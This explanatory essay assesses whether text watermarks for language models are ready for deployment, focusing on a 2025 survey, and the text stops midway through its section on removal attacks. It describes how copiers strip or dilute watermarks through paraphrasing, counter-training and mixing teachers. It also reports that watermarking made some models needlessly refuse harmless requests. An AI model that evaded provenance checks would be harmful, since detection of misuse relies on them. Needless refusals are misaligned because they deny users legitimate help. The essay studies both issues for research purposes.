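# Are text watermarks for large language models ready for deployment? The 2025 systematization by Dang and colleagues, and the evidence since

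## What the paper asks and how the watermarks it tests work

A text watermark for a large language model is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a program with the right key, or one trained to find it, can detect it. The method works because most unfinished sentences have several acceptable continuations. If secret numbers influence the choice among them, a few hundred small choices add up to evidence of where the text came from. Research on these schemes grew quickly in 2023, when several groups published designs within months of one another.

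In June 2025, Kieu Dang, Phung Lai and five co-authors, from four American universities and Microsoft, reviewed that work in "SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?" SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a genre of computer-security paper that organises and assesses existing research. Dang and colleagues also tested seven published watermarks on four open models of about seven billion parameters each. They concluded that watermarks "are not ready for real-world deployments" because watermarking reduces the usefulness of the model's output too much.

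### The threat: copying a model through its paid interface

Whether a watermark is ready depends on its purpose, and Dang and colleagues are most concerned with protection against model stealing. Companies sell access to their language models through an interface that takes in prompts and returns text, so customers never see the model's internals. A dishonest customer can still write many prompts for some task, collect the answers, and train another model on the pairs until it behaves like the original in that domain. This practice is also called unauthorized distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the copy the student. The customer can then sell a cheaper rival service or study the copy for weaknesses that the original shares.

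As a defence, the provider watermarks everything it sells. When a suspicious rival model appears, the provider collects text from it and runs a detector, which scores the text for the watermark. The paper calls this detector an "IP checker" (IP stands for intellectual property). If a large enough share of the texts scores positive, the provider may flag the rival model as stolen.

The text being tested comes from the student, whose owner adds no watermark. The detector therefore finds the teacher's watermark only if the student picked up the pattern in training and reproduces it in new text. Researchers call this tendency radioactivity. Reliable detection in the teacher's own text does not show that the student will reproduce the watermark.

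The more familiar purpose of a text watermark is to show that a machine wrote something. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, wrote about election manipulation, fake news and cheating on coursework. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, had platform moderators and teachers in mind. They noted that their watermark, unlike those planted in training data to influence the models trained on it, does not have to be learnable. Dang and colleagues therefore judge these schemes largely as a defence against copying, although they were designed mainly to identify machine-written text, and a scheme that does well at one of these jobs could do badly at the other.

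### Where a watermark can enter

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model takes in the text so far, including the prompt, and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: a token k with logit l_k receives the probability

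p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Some draws are nearly forced, as after "Barack", where "Obama" has almost all the probability. At other points, dozens of tokens have a fair chance. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, and every scheme below needs some entropy because a watermark can only work where more than one token could be chosen.

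Dang and colleagues sort watermarks by the point at which they intervene. One family changes the logits to make some tokens more likely. Another leaves the logits alone and changes how single tokens or whole sentences are sampled. A third builds the watermark into the model during training, for instance so that it responds in a particular way to trigger phrases. The remaining methods are varied and include combinations of the others. For example, the hybrid version in *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025) chooses between a logit watermark and a sampling watermark for each token, based on how spread out the probabilities are and how close in meaning the leading candidates are.

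The seven schemes in the experiments all come from the first two families. KGW, Unigram, SIR, Adaptive and UPV change logits, while EXP and SemStamp act on sampling. The experiments include no trigger-phrase watermarks, which is a real limit for a paper about stolen models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that these watermarks serve mainly to identify unauthorized misuse of a model.

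### KGW: a bonus for green tokens

KGW takes its name from the surnames of the first three authors of the 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and most of the other schemes are variations on it. To write each token, the software does the following:

1. It feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a pseudorandom function together with a secret key. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
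2. It uses that output as a seed to split the vocabulary in two. A fraction γ of the tokens forms the green list, and the rest form the red list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and draws a token as usual.

The next token gets a new split, since the preceding token has changed.

Dang and colleagues write that the generator behind the lists is "seeded by the input prompt", which is imprecise. The prompt supplies the seed only at the start of the answer, and after that the answer's own neighbouring tokens do. Anyone with the key can therefore rebuild the lists from a suspicious essay alone, which matters because the person checking it rarely has the prompt.

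The bonus has little effect when one token is already much more likely than the rest. A common setting, δ = 2, multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If a green and a red token each start at 50 per cent, the green one rises to 88 per cent. If the red token starts at 99 per cent and the green one at 1 per cent, the red token still comes up 93 per cent of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens outright, but reject it because it would sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

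The detector needs neither the language model nor the prompt. It goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens that someone wrote without the key, about γT should be green by chance. With G for the actual count, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the surplus of green tokens in units of its expected chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 140 tokens turn out green. Chance predicts 100. The denominator is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which a 200-token text passes once it has 129 green tokens. In theory that threshold gives a false-positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, of 3 in 100,000.

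The theoretical rate assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, but repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times will contain thirty green tokens that all result from one random assignment. The designers address this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

In their own trial, which used 200-token continuations of news text with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, an average of about 160 tokens per text were green, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model was repeating text from its training data.

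The number of preceding tokens that go into the seed, h, also shapes nearly all the later designs. With h = 1, an observer who collects enough output can work out the lists by counting which tokens follow which. A larger h makes this much harder, because every combination of h tokens has its own list, but it also makes the watermark more fragile. With h = 5, changing one token also scrambles the lists at the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3 for the simple version of the scheme.

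### EXP: a secret sequence decides the draw

EXP, the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the source of randomness used for sampling. Ordinary sampling uses fresh random numbers for each token and then discards them. With EXP, the provider generates a long sequence of random numbers once, keeps it as the key, and uses it to choose each token.

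The paper explains the principle with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. At each position, the key contains a number u between 0 and 1. The software writes 0 if u is no greater than the model's probability for 0, and writes 1 otherwise. Since u is uniformly distributed, 0 appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it. But anyone who has the key can see that low values of u tend to coincide with 0s and high values with 1s.

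For a real vocabulary, each position in the key holds a separate random number ξ_i for every token i, and the software picks the token with the smallest value of

−log(ξ_i) / p_i.

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.7 and "big" 0.3, and the key holds 0.5 for "large" and 0.9 for "big". Then −log(ξ_i)/p_i is 0.99 for "large" and 0.35 for "big", so the rule picks "big", which has the smaller value. Over many random keys, though, it still picks "large" 70 per cent of the time, because each −log(ξ_i)/p_i follows an exponential distribution with rate p_i, and the i-th of these variables is the smallest with probability p_i. EXP is named after this rule, exponential minimum sampling, which came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

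To detect the mark, the program looks for tokens that had high numbers in the key. The text could have started at any point in the key sequence, and a user may have cut off its beginning, so the program slides the text along the key and keeps the best match. It then repeats the search with many unrelated random keys. If the true key fits better than nearly all of them, the text is very probably watermarked. A variant, EXP-edit, also allows for inserted and deleted tokens when aligning the text with the key.

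A watermark like this is distribution-preserving, meaning that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this "distortion-free". In their scheme, the guarantee holds for a single answer as long as the key sequence is at least as long as the answer, but a longer key sequence slows detection. By this definition, EXP should reduce text quality little, if at all, which is relevant to interpreting the perplexity figures that Dang and colleagues report for it.

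The long sequence avoids a problem that Kuditipudi and colleagues found when they tried the simpler KGW-style seeding from the preceding token. When they asked a model for lists, every comma produced the same random numbers for the token after it, and the lists degenerated into repetition.

Leaving the probabilities unchanged makes a watermark harder to detect. If a model always gives the same answer, a distribution-preserving watermark cannot mark it at all. With Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, the authors could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of the answers at the 1 per cent significance level. The answers had a median length of about 100 tokens. KGW did noticeably better on the same prompts, which the authors attributed largely to its distortion of the text, which gave the detector a stronger signal.

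### SynthID-Text: a tournament between candidates

Dang and colleagues cite several other sampling schemes without testing them, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This omission matters because Google was already using SynthID-Text in its Gemini assistant when they wrote the paper. As Dathathri and colleagues describe it, the software combines the last four tokens with a key to make a seed, much as KGW does. It uses the seed to derive m scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off. In the first round, the token in each pair with the higher score on the first function wins, and ties are settled at random. The winners are then paired and compared on the second function, and so on until one token remains. With m = 3, there are eight candidates and three rounds,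 though Dathathri and colleagues mostly used m = 30.

The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and watermarked text scores higher than chance. The tournament is distribution-preserving when each match has two candidates. Using more than two strengthens the mark but somewhat lowers text quality, so one design covers both approaches. The entropy limit still applies. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which accompanied an open-source release, warns that the mark works less well on factual answers, because their wording can't vary as much without becoming less accurate.

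### The other five schemes

Unigram, from Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, is KGW with h = 0, so it uses one fixed green list for every token. An edit therefore affects only the token it changes, not the green list for the next one. Zhao and colleagues prove that Unigram withstands twice as many edits as KGW. However, a patient observer can learn a single list far more easily than thousands of changing ones.

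SIR is meant to avoid that trade-off by basing the bonuses on meaning. In *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a second language model converts all the preceding text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small trained network turns those numbers into a bonus or a penalty for each token. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should leave the bonuses nearly unchanged. But SIR's statistics are less clean than KGW's, because the average score for unwatermarked text is only approximately zero, and the paper offers no guarantee for kinds of text unlike the training data.

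*Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu and Bu, 2024) introduces Adaptive, which also bases its bonuses on the meaning of the earlier text but marks only tokens where the entropy is high. A small auxiliary model measures the entropy, so the detector can determine which tokens to count without the original model or the prompt.

With KGW, anyone who has the key to check a text can also use it to forge one. Producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model is called a spoofing attack. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduces UPV, which separates detection from watermarking by using one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it. The provider can publish the detection network because it is hard to use it to work out the rule for adding the mark.

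*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) differs most from KGW because it marks whole sentences instead of tokens. It divides the space of possible sentence meanings into regions (eight in the main setting) and uses the previous sentence to choose a quarter of them as valid. The model redrafts each sentence until a draft lands in a valid region or the software reaches a maximum number of attempts. The detector applies the z formula to sentences, so a 200-token text gives it only a handful of data points. SemStamp changes the distribution of the model's output, because it discards drafts the model would otherwise have used. Dang and colleagues describe the sampling family as leaving that distribution unaltered, which is true of EXP but not of SemStamp.

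### What counts as an effective watermark

Dang and colleagues set three requirements for a watermark. It should have little effect on text quality, which they propose to measure with accuracy on standard tests and with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text (more fluent text usually has lower perplexity). The detector should find the watermark reliably. The watermark should also resist removal attacks, in which someone rewords the text until the detector no longer finds it.

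These three requirements are sensible, and the experiments address them all. But the list sets no limit on false positives, although a wrong accusation of theft or cheating could be harmful. It also omits resistance to spoofing, which the paper discusses elsewhere, and does not require that a student model inherit the watermark. If the student doesn't inherit it, the provider has no watermark to detect in a stolen copy.

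## What the experiments found: source identification and text quality

Dang and colleagues tested whether a program could identify which model had written a text, and how much each watermark damaged the writing. They ran the seven watermarks on LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B and Falcon 7B, all open models from 2022 or 2023. They drew 10,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples of news-like text at random from C4, a public collection of web pages. The first 200 tokens of each sample were the prompt, and the next 200 were the reference continuation.

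### Telling four models apart

Every watermark comes with its own detector, which Dang and colleagues describe as a program that separates one model's watermarked output from the same model's ordinary output. They doubted that this was enough, because a provider may have to judge text that could have come from many models. If a watermark shifts a model's style, the text might resemble another model's ordinary output. They therefore trained what they call a cross-model classifier to identify which model wrote a text.

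Their worry makes sense for detectors that learn from examples. It applies much less to a test that uses a secret key, such as KGW's count of green tokens, because a similar style does not raise that count.

The experiment tested four models in three settings: with no watermarks, with one model watermarked at a time, and with all four carrying the same scheme. The authors tried eight classifiers, ranging from an LSTM, a type of neural network older than today's language models, to small language models such as GPT-2 and T5. They graded each classifier by F1 score, which combines precision (how often it is right when it names a model) and recall (the share of that model's texts it finds). Blind guessing among four models would score about 25 per cent.

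Most classifiers scored above 70 per cent on text without a watermark. The LSTM did best, at 86 per cent, and T5 did worst, at 47 per cent, although T5 reached 64 per cent with 100,000 training samples. Watermarks raised the scores by 2 to 31 points, and the classifier built on a small OPT model reached 98 per cent with EXP or SemStamp. The paper's claim that every classifier exceeded 90 per cent on watermarked text can't be right, because the same passage puts T5 at 78 per cent.

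Dang and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that watermarks protect a provider's property. But the classifier never receives a key, and it can use any regularity that separates the models, including damage to the text. A scheme that made one model misspell every tenth word would therefore score very well. EXP and SemStamp, which produced the 98 per cent score, are also the two schemes with the highest perplexity.

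The classifier also chooses only among the four models as sources, with no option for human writing, so the scores don't measure how often it would attribute a person's writing to a model. The authors did not train a student model on watermarked text and test its output, which a test of model stealing would require.

### Perplexity, and the puzzle of EXP

The case against deployment rests mainly on perplexity. For a text of T tokens x_1, …, x_T, a scoring model computes

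perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Dang and colleagues report these values:

| Scheme | Average perplexity | Lowest and highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 3.35 | 2.68 to 3.61 |
| KGW | 4.03 | 3.37 to 4.46 |
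| UPV | 4.59 | 3.45 to 5.81 |
| Unigram | 9.65 | 5.50 to 13.71 |
| Adaptive | 11.36 | 5.47 to 15.77 |
| SIR | 12.92 | 7.05 to 19.72 |
| EXP | 20.12 | 7.06 to 33.61 |
| SemStamp | 36.85 | 7.52 to 76.91 |

Any scheme that changes the logits should raise perplexity somewhat, because the bonus it adds to some tokens pushes the model away from those with the highest probability. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry a longer message, reports that its own logit-based scheme also raised median perplexity, from 4.22 to 9.58 on 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B.

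Dang and colleagues report that EXP's perplexity averages six times the baseline, with a doubling on LLaMA-2 and a more than ninefold rise on Mistral. This is unexpected because EXP is distribution-preserving, so it should hardly change perplexity. Sampling watermarks are known to cause repetition when the same random numbers recur, but that would lower perplexity. *WeaveMark* (2026) notes that repeated tokens are easy to predict, so repetitive text gets an artificially low perplexity whether or not it carries a watermark.

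The most likely explanation is a difference in decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. The best-known setting is temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. If a model gives "large" a probability of 0.7 and "big" 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, which lowers perplexity. If the unwatermarked baseline used a low temperature, or another rule that favoured likely tokens, while the EXP code sampled from the model's full distribution, EXP would look much worse even if it worked as designed. Dathathri and colleagues guard against this by applying SynthID-Text after temperature and similar adjustments, so that the watermark preserves the adjusted distribution.

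This is an inference, since Dang and colleagues do not state a decoding temperature. Other work shows that the decoding method can affect perplexity a good deal. Zhao and colleagues found much lower perplexity with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation overall, than with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the likelier tokens. Beam search also gave shorter texts with repeated words, so lower perplexity did not mean better writing. In *dgMARK* (2026), the same KGW bonus raised perplexity from 4.03 to 4.33 when the model always took its top choice, and from 4.21 to 5.59 when it drew at random. That paper used diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right, so the effects may not be the same size in models that do.

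Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the kind of comparison that would settle the matter for EXP, but they tested SynthID-Text in its distribution-preserving form. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated a watermarked and an unwatermarked answer with the same random seed and sampling settings. They then generated another unwatermarked answer with a different seed to see how much ordinary runs differ. The watermark changed mean perplexity by −0.3 per cent on both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while changing the seed moved it by 0.0 and +1.5 per cent respectively. Like EXP, this form of SynthID-Text preserves the model's output distribution, which should keep perplexity steady, and here it did. A sixfold rise therefore looks much more like a fault in the comparison than an effect of this type of watermark.

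SemStamp's effect on text quality is harder to dismiss, because it discards sentences the model would otherwise have written. But its perplexity was ten times as high on OPT as on Falcon, so the average is a poor measure of how much the scheme degrades text.

### Exam scores and changed numbers

Dang and colleagues also tested the watermarked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. KGW, EXP, Unigram and UPV lowered scores by at most 2.3 percentage points on any model. EXP, despite its high perplexity, lowered Mistral's score only from 58.9 to 58.7 per cent. SIR and Adaptive did far worse, with Mistral falling to 20.9 per cent under SIR and 37.9 per cent under Adaptive. They left out SemStamp because it works on whole sentences.

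The results for two of the four models, OPT and Falcon, are almost uninformative here. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and without any watermark OPT scored 24.8 and Falcon 27.2. They showed almost no knowledge that a watermark could impair. For SIR and Adaptive, Dang and colleagues used the publicly available auxiliary models without adapting them to the task, which they attribute to a lack of time and computing power. SIR's scores on Mistral, OPT and Falcon are below the guessing rate, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer. The SIR and Adaptive results show that a careless installation can ruin a model, but they don't measure how much the schemes harm a model when set up properly.

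In the paper's most striking example, LLaMA-2 was given a piece of financial news that breaks off just before the week's change in the Nasdaq share index. Without a watermark, the model wrote that the Nasdaq had dropped 0.7 per cent and that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.5 per cent. The two figures became 0.6 and 1.9 per cent with EXP, and 1.2 and 3.3 per cent with Unigram. Dang and colleagues conclude that watermarks endanger financial reporting, legal documents and other work that depends on exact values.

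The example doesn't support that conclusion. The prompt includes the falls in the Dow (0.8 per cent) and the S&P 500 (0.9 per cent), but not the Nasdaq figure or the growth rate. The unwatermarked model therefore made those numbers up too, and another unwatermarked run might well have produced different ones. Showing harm would have required putting the correct figures in the prompt, asking for a summary, and counting how often the watermarked and unwatermarked models copied them wrongly.

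The text-quality results seem to give only limited support to the verdict of "not ready". KGW and UPV raised average perplexity by 21 and 37 per cent and lowered exam scores only slightly. The worst results come from one scheme with an implausible perplexity, two that Dang and colleagues had not adapted, and SemStamp. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm. Its remarks on the experiments describe a "moderate impact on model utility" and add that watermarked output remains useful, but its overall verdict treats the same harm as a reason not to deploy. Dang and colleagues don't say how much loss of quality would be acceptable, so a reader can't tell which schemes failed and by how much.

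### What users noticed

Google tested a watermark on real users before Dang and colleagues published. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a version of the assistant with the distribution-preserving form of SynthID-Text, and an equal number to an unwatermarked version. They then compared user ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

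The same researchers also ran a smaller test and published its data. The open model Gemma 7B-IT answered 3,000 questions with and without a watermark, and human raters compared the answers on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The raters showed no significant preference on any of the five measures.

Google's trial is much better evidence about ordinary chat than perplexity scores from four old models, and it counts heavily against any general claim that watermarks spoil text. But thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure. Users may not notice a wrong drug name in a fluent answer, and a total over millions of conversations can hide harm in a small specialised group. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the trial itself and published only aggregate results. They also note that one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike,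 a drawback that ratings of single answers would miss.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the watermark on 364 programming problems. The share of programs that passed their tests was 0.4 percentage points higher with the watermark on Gemma and 3.1 points lower on Llama, a loss larger than chance would explain. When set to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts, the detector caught only 39 per cent of watermarked 200-token prose answers and 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than chance. These low detection rates limit the watermark's usefulness, even if readers can't notice it. The detector was a simple one that averages the token scores, and a trained one might do better.

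### Where watermarks do cause harm

The more worrying evidence comes from studies that tested more than fluency. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether models watermarked with KGW or a Gumbel watermark remained truthful and still refused dangerous requests. Phan is also a co-author of the paper by Dang and colleagues. The Gumbel watermark selects tokens by a rule mathematically equivalent to EXP's but derives its random numbers from the preceding tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both watermarks lowered the scores of all four models in the main test, and KGW lowered them more.

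The effect on refusals depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini more often refused harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). These needless refusals rose by 14.2 per cent under KGW and 43.5 per cent under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless questions but gave more unsafe answers. Needless refusals hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Gumbel's large effect is odd because the scheme should preserve the model's probabilities. Verma and colleagues point out that it constrains the randomness of sampling and so alters how individual answers develop. A single fixed key may make this worse. If every conversation ends with the same few formatting tokens before the model replies, a scheme that seeds from those tokens would use the same random numbers for the first word of every answer, and the first word often determines whether the model helps or refuses.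 The resulting bias would cancel out over many keys but persist for a provider that used only one. This mechanism is a conjecture, though it would fit the large shifts in some models and almost none in others.

Verma and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, higher than the roughly 0.7 they describe as typical in practice, but they found appreciable harm at any temperature above 0.6. As a remedy, they propose generating two to four watermarked answers and having a separate model, trained to score answers, choose the best. This largely restored truthfulness and safety and barely affected detection, but it multiplies the work of generating text. The original Gumbel watermark produces the same answer every time for a given prompt and seed, so the remedy also required changing that watermark in a way that gave up exact preservation of the probabilities.

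Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested five watermarks on medical questions, using 11 language models and 7 models that also read images. Most combinations of watermark and model looked safe when judged by exam accuracy. The researchers then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check the reasoning behind the answers for invented terms, misused terms and contradictions. A physician also annotated 650 of the outputs without knowing which were watermarked, and agreed well with Gemini on invented terms but only moderately on misused ones.

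Watermarking often made the reasoning worse while the final answer stayed right. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 11.4 to 26.3 per cent under a strong setting of SynthID-Text, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Watermarked models wrote "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. MMLU scores and thumbs-up clicks would miss these errors. Perplexity was no better as a warning. KGW clearly raised it on Gemma-3-12B without hurting accuracy, while another scheme reduced the accuracy of the medical model UltraMedical-70B by 31 points with only a moderate rise in perplexity. Dang and colleagues were right to worry about quality, but perplexity, their main measure, is a poor guide to this kind of damage.

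The Gemini trial and the medical study are compatible because they tested different strengths of SynthID-Text. In the medical study, Rieff and colleagues strengthened each watermark, where they could, until the detector caught at least 99 per cent of watermarked answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. For SynthID-Text on Phi-4, this meant five candidates in each match of the tournament, whereas the Gemini trial used the distribution-preserving version with two. With two, Phi-4 scored 81.2 per cent, against 81.5 without a watermark, but the detector caught only 48.4 per cent of the watermarked answers. Confident errors stayed near 14 per cent of answers as detection rose from 48 to 84 per cent, then climbed to 25 per cent when detection reached 99 per cent.

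DipMark, a distribution-preserving watermark, did the least damage of the five, although it still significantly increased flawed reasoning on Phi-4. Its detector caught only 59.8 per cent of Phi-4's answers, so some of its advantage probably comes from a weaker signal. The damage was greatest in small models and those specialised in medicine, while Llama-3.1-70B was stable under all five schemes. This suggests that results from seven-billion-parameter models may overstate the harm to larger ones, but size does not reliably protect a model. Verma and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were less sensitive to KGW and more sensitive to Gumbel on safety. Rieff and colleagues tested only open models on single multiple-choice questions, so the effect on long conversations or clinical reports is unknown.

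Rieff and colleagues found that watermarking only the final answer avoids most of the damage in models that write out their reasoning first. A very strong KGW bonus on everything Qwen-3.5-27B wrote lowered its score on medical licensing questions from 94.6 to 77.1 per cent. With the same bonus on the final answer alone, the model scored 94.1 per cent, and the detector still caught 98.8 per cent of the answers.

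## Model copying, removal and forgery

Dang and colleagues want watermarks to expose stolen models, but they left open whether a model trained on a watermarked model's output inherits the watermark. Other researchers have tested this, and their results depend heavily on the watermark's design and on how much access the provider has to the suspected copy.

### Whether a student inherits the watermark

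Radioactivity is possible because a student learns to reproduce its teacher's word choices, including those the watermark caused. For example, if KGW's green list after "the" contains "big" but not "large", the teacher will write "the big" slightly more often, and a student trained on enough of its text will too. This happens even if the copier doesn't have the key, and the provider can detect even a faint preference with enough of the student's text.

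How much of the watermark a student model learns depends heavily on the size of the context window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. With one fixed list, as in Unigram, the student sees the same preferences in every training sentence. With a window of three tokens, each three-token combination has its own list, and most combinations are too rare in the training data for the student to learn much about their lists.

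In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect. They had the open model GLM-4-9b-chat write 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, trained Llama-7b on them, and ran the detector on text that Llama-7b then wrote from unrelated web passages. The table gives the median p-value for blocks of one million tokens. A p-value is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high.

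| Context window | KGW | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rule) | 6 × 10^−25979 | 6 × 10^−4028 |
| One token | 5 × 10^−2537 | 6 × 10^−887 |
| Two tokens | 2 × 10^−23 | 0.58 |
| Three tokens | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A thousand tokens of the student's text were enough to detect KGW beyond doubt when the watermark used a fixed list, but a million tokens showed no sign of it when the watermark used a window of three. The published design of SynthID-Text uses a window of four, so a provider who ran this kind of test on a student of such a model would probably find no trace of the watermark.

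*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, seems to contradict this. It compared SynthID-Text, the Gumbel watermark and Meta's own TextSeal, all with a window of three tokens. TextSeal is a Gumbel watermark that switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems under each scheme. After discarding wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter student on the 2,000 to 2,400 that remained. Copying raised the student's score on a school mathematics test from 64.5 per cent to between 75 and 80 per cent.

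All three watermarks were detectable in the student model, with p-values of about 10^−14 for SynthID-Text, 10^−25 for Gumbel and 10^−36 for TextSeal. TextSeal's result was the strongest partly because its detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens and the student had more usable TextSeal solutions to train on. When every scheme had the same amount of training data, Gumbel gave the strongest signal. The exact exponents are not very reliable, because the paper also reports 10^−110 for TextSeal in what appears to be the same test, but any of these values would rule out chance.

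The two studies' findings are compatible because they tested the student differently. Pan and colleagues examined new text, in which the three-token combinations from training seldom recur. Sander and colleagues fed the original solutions back into the student and recorded which token it rated most probable at each position, so their test covered every combination from training. A provider can run this second test only with access to the student model itself and a record of the answers the copier collected. That might be feasible if the copier releases the student's weights publicly, but much less so if the student is available only through a paid interface.

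### Testing a rival through its answers alone

In October 2026 an overlapping team at Meta published a test for this harder case. The method in Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), *Watermark Basins*, looks for the watermark's overall effect on training instead of counting individual tokens:

1. The provider collects the suspicious model's answers to new questions on one subject, such as mathematics.
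2. It has the teacher answer a separate set of questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, it calculates the direction in which training on them would push the weights of a small reference model.
4. It subtracts the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, since these reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
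5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match that of the suspicious model.

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 student models for each window size, built from 24 starting models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of students with a one-token window and 45 per cent with a three-token window. An earlier test, which counts favoured tokens in the student's answers, detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so they pose little threat to a provider.

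This is a large improvement, but detection depends on which questions the provider asks. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test caught 83 per cent of student models on problems from the collection they had trained on, 10 per cent on a different set of school mathematics problems, and 1 per cent on ordinary chat, which is no better than chance. It also did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training answers carried the watermark. Further training on ordinary text could also hide the watermark. With a one-token window, a round of training on general reasoning data cut detection to 1 per cent, although a test with access to the weights and the original answers still caught 82 per cent.

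Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a provider that screens 1,000 innocent models should expect to flag one. More decoy keys would allow a stricter threshold but would require generating more text.

Pan and colleagues tested ways that copiers who suspect a watermark might try to remove it. Rewriting the training data with an ordinary paraphrasing model weakened the watermark that the student model inherited, but did not reliably remove the strongest versions. It also lowered the student's scores on a test of written answers by 15 to 32 per cent. A second approach, counteracting the watermark inside the finished student, brought every p-value above 0.01 and reduced no benchmark score by as much as 5 per cent.

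Pan and colleagues describe this second approach as thorough removal, but their figures only partly support that. For KGW with a fixed list, the p-value after the attack was 0.08 on 1,000 tokens, 0.03 on 2,000 and 0.01 on 3,000. It declined in the same way with a one-token window. This steady decline as the text gets longer indicates that the watermark was weakened but not removed, and a provider who collected a hundred times as much text would probably still detect it. With larger windows, there was much less watermark to remove.

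A student model may also lose the watermark without any attack if its owner trains it on the output of several models. When Pan and colleagues mixed equal amounts of text from a KGW teacher and a SynthID-Text teacher, the p-value rose from about 10^−28 to 10^−8 for KGW and from about 10^−10 to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. As they added more teachers, each with its own KGW key, detection became steadily harder while the student maintained its performance. Their experiments covered one teacher and two small students, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models. Still, a company that builds a training set from many sources could escape detection without trying to.

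### Removing the mark by rewriting

Someone passing off a single essay has an easier task than someone copying a model, because they have only one text to change. Dang and colleagues tested three removal attacks on watermarked text from LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The first, which they call WMremoval, makes repeated small changes while trying to preserve quality. The second, Dipper, is a language model built for paraphrasing that rewords and reorders text. The third replaces random words with synonyms. All three largely defeated the detectors, and Dipper also made the cross-model classifier much less accurate.

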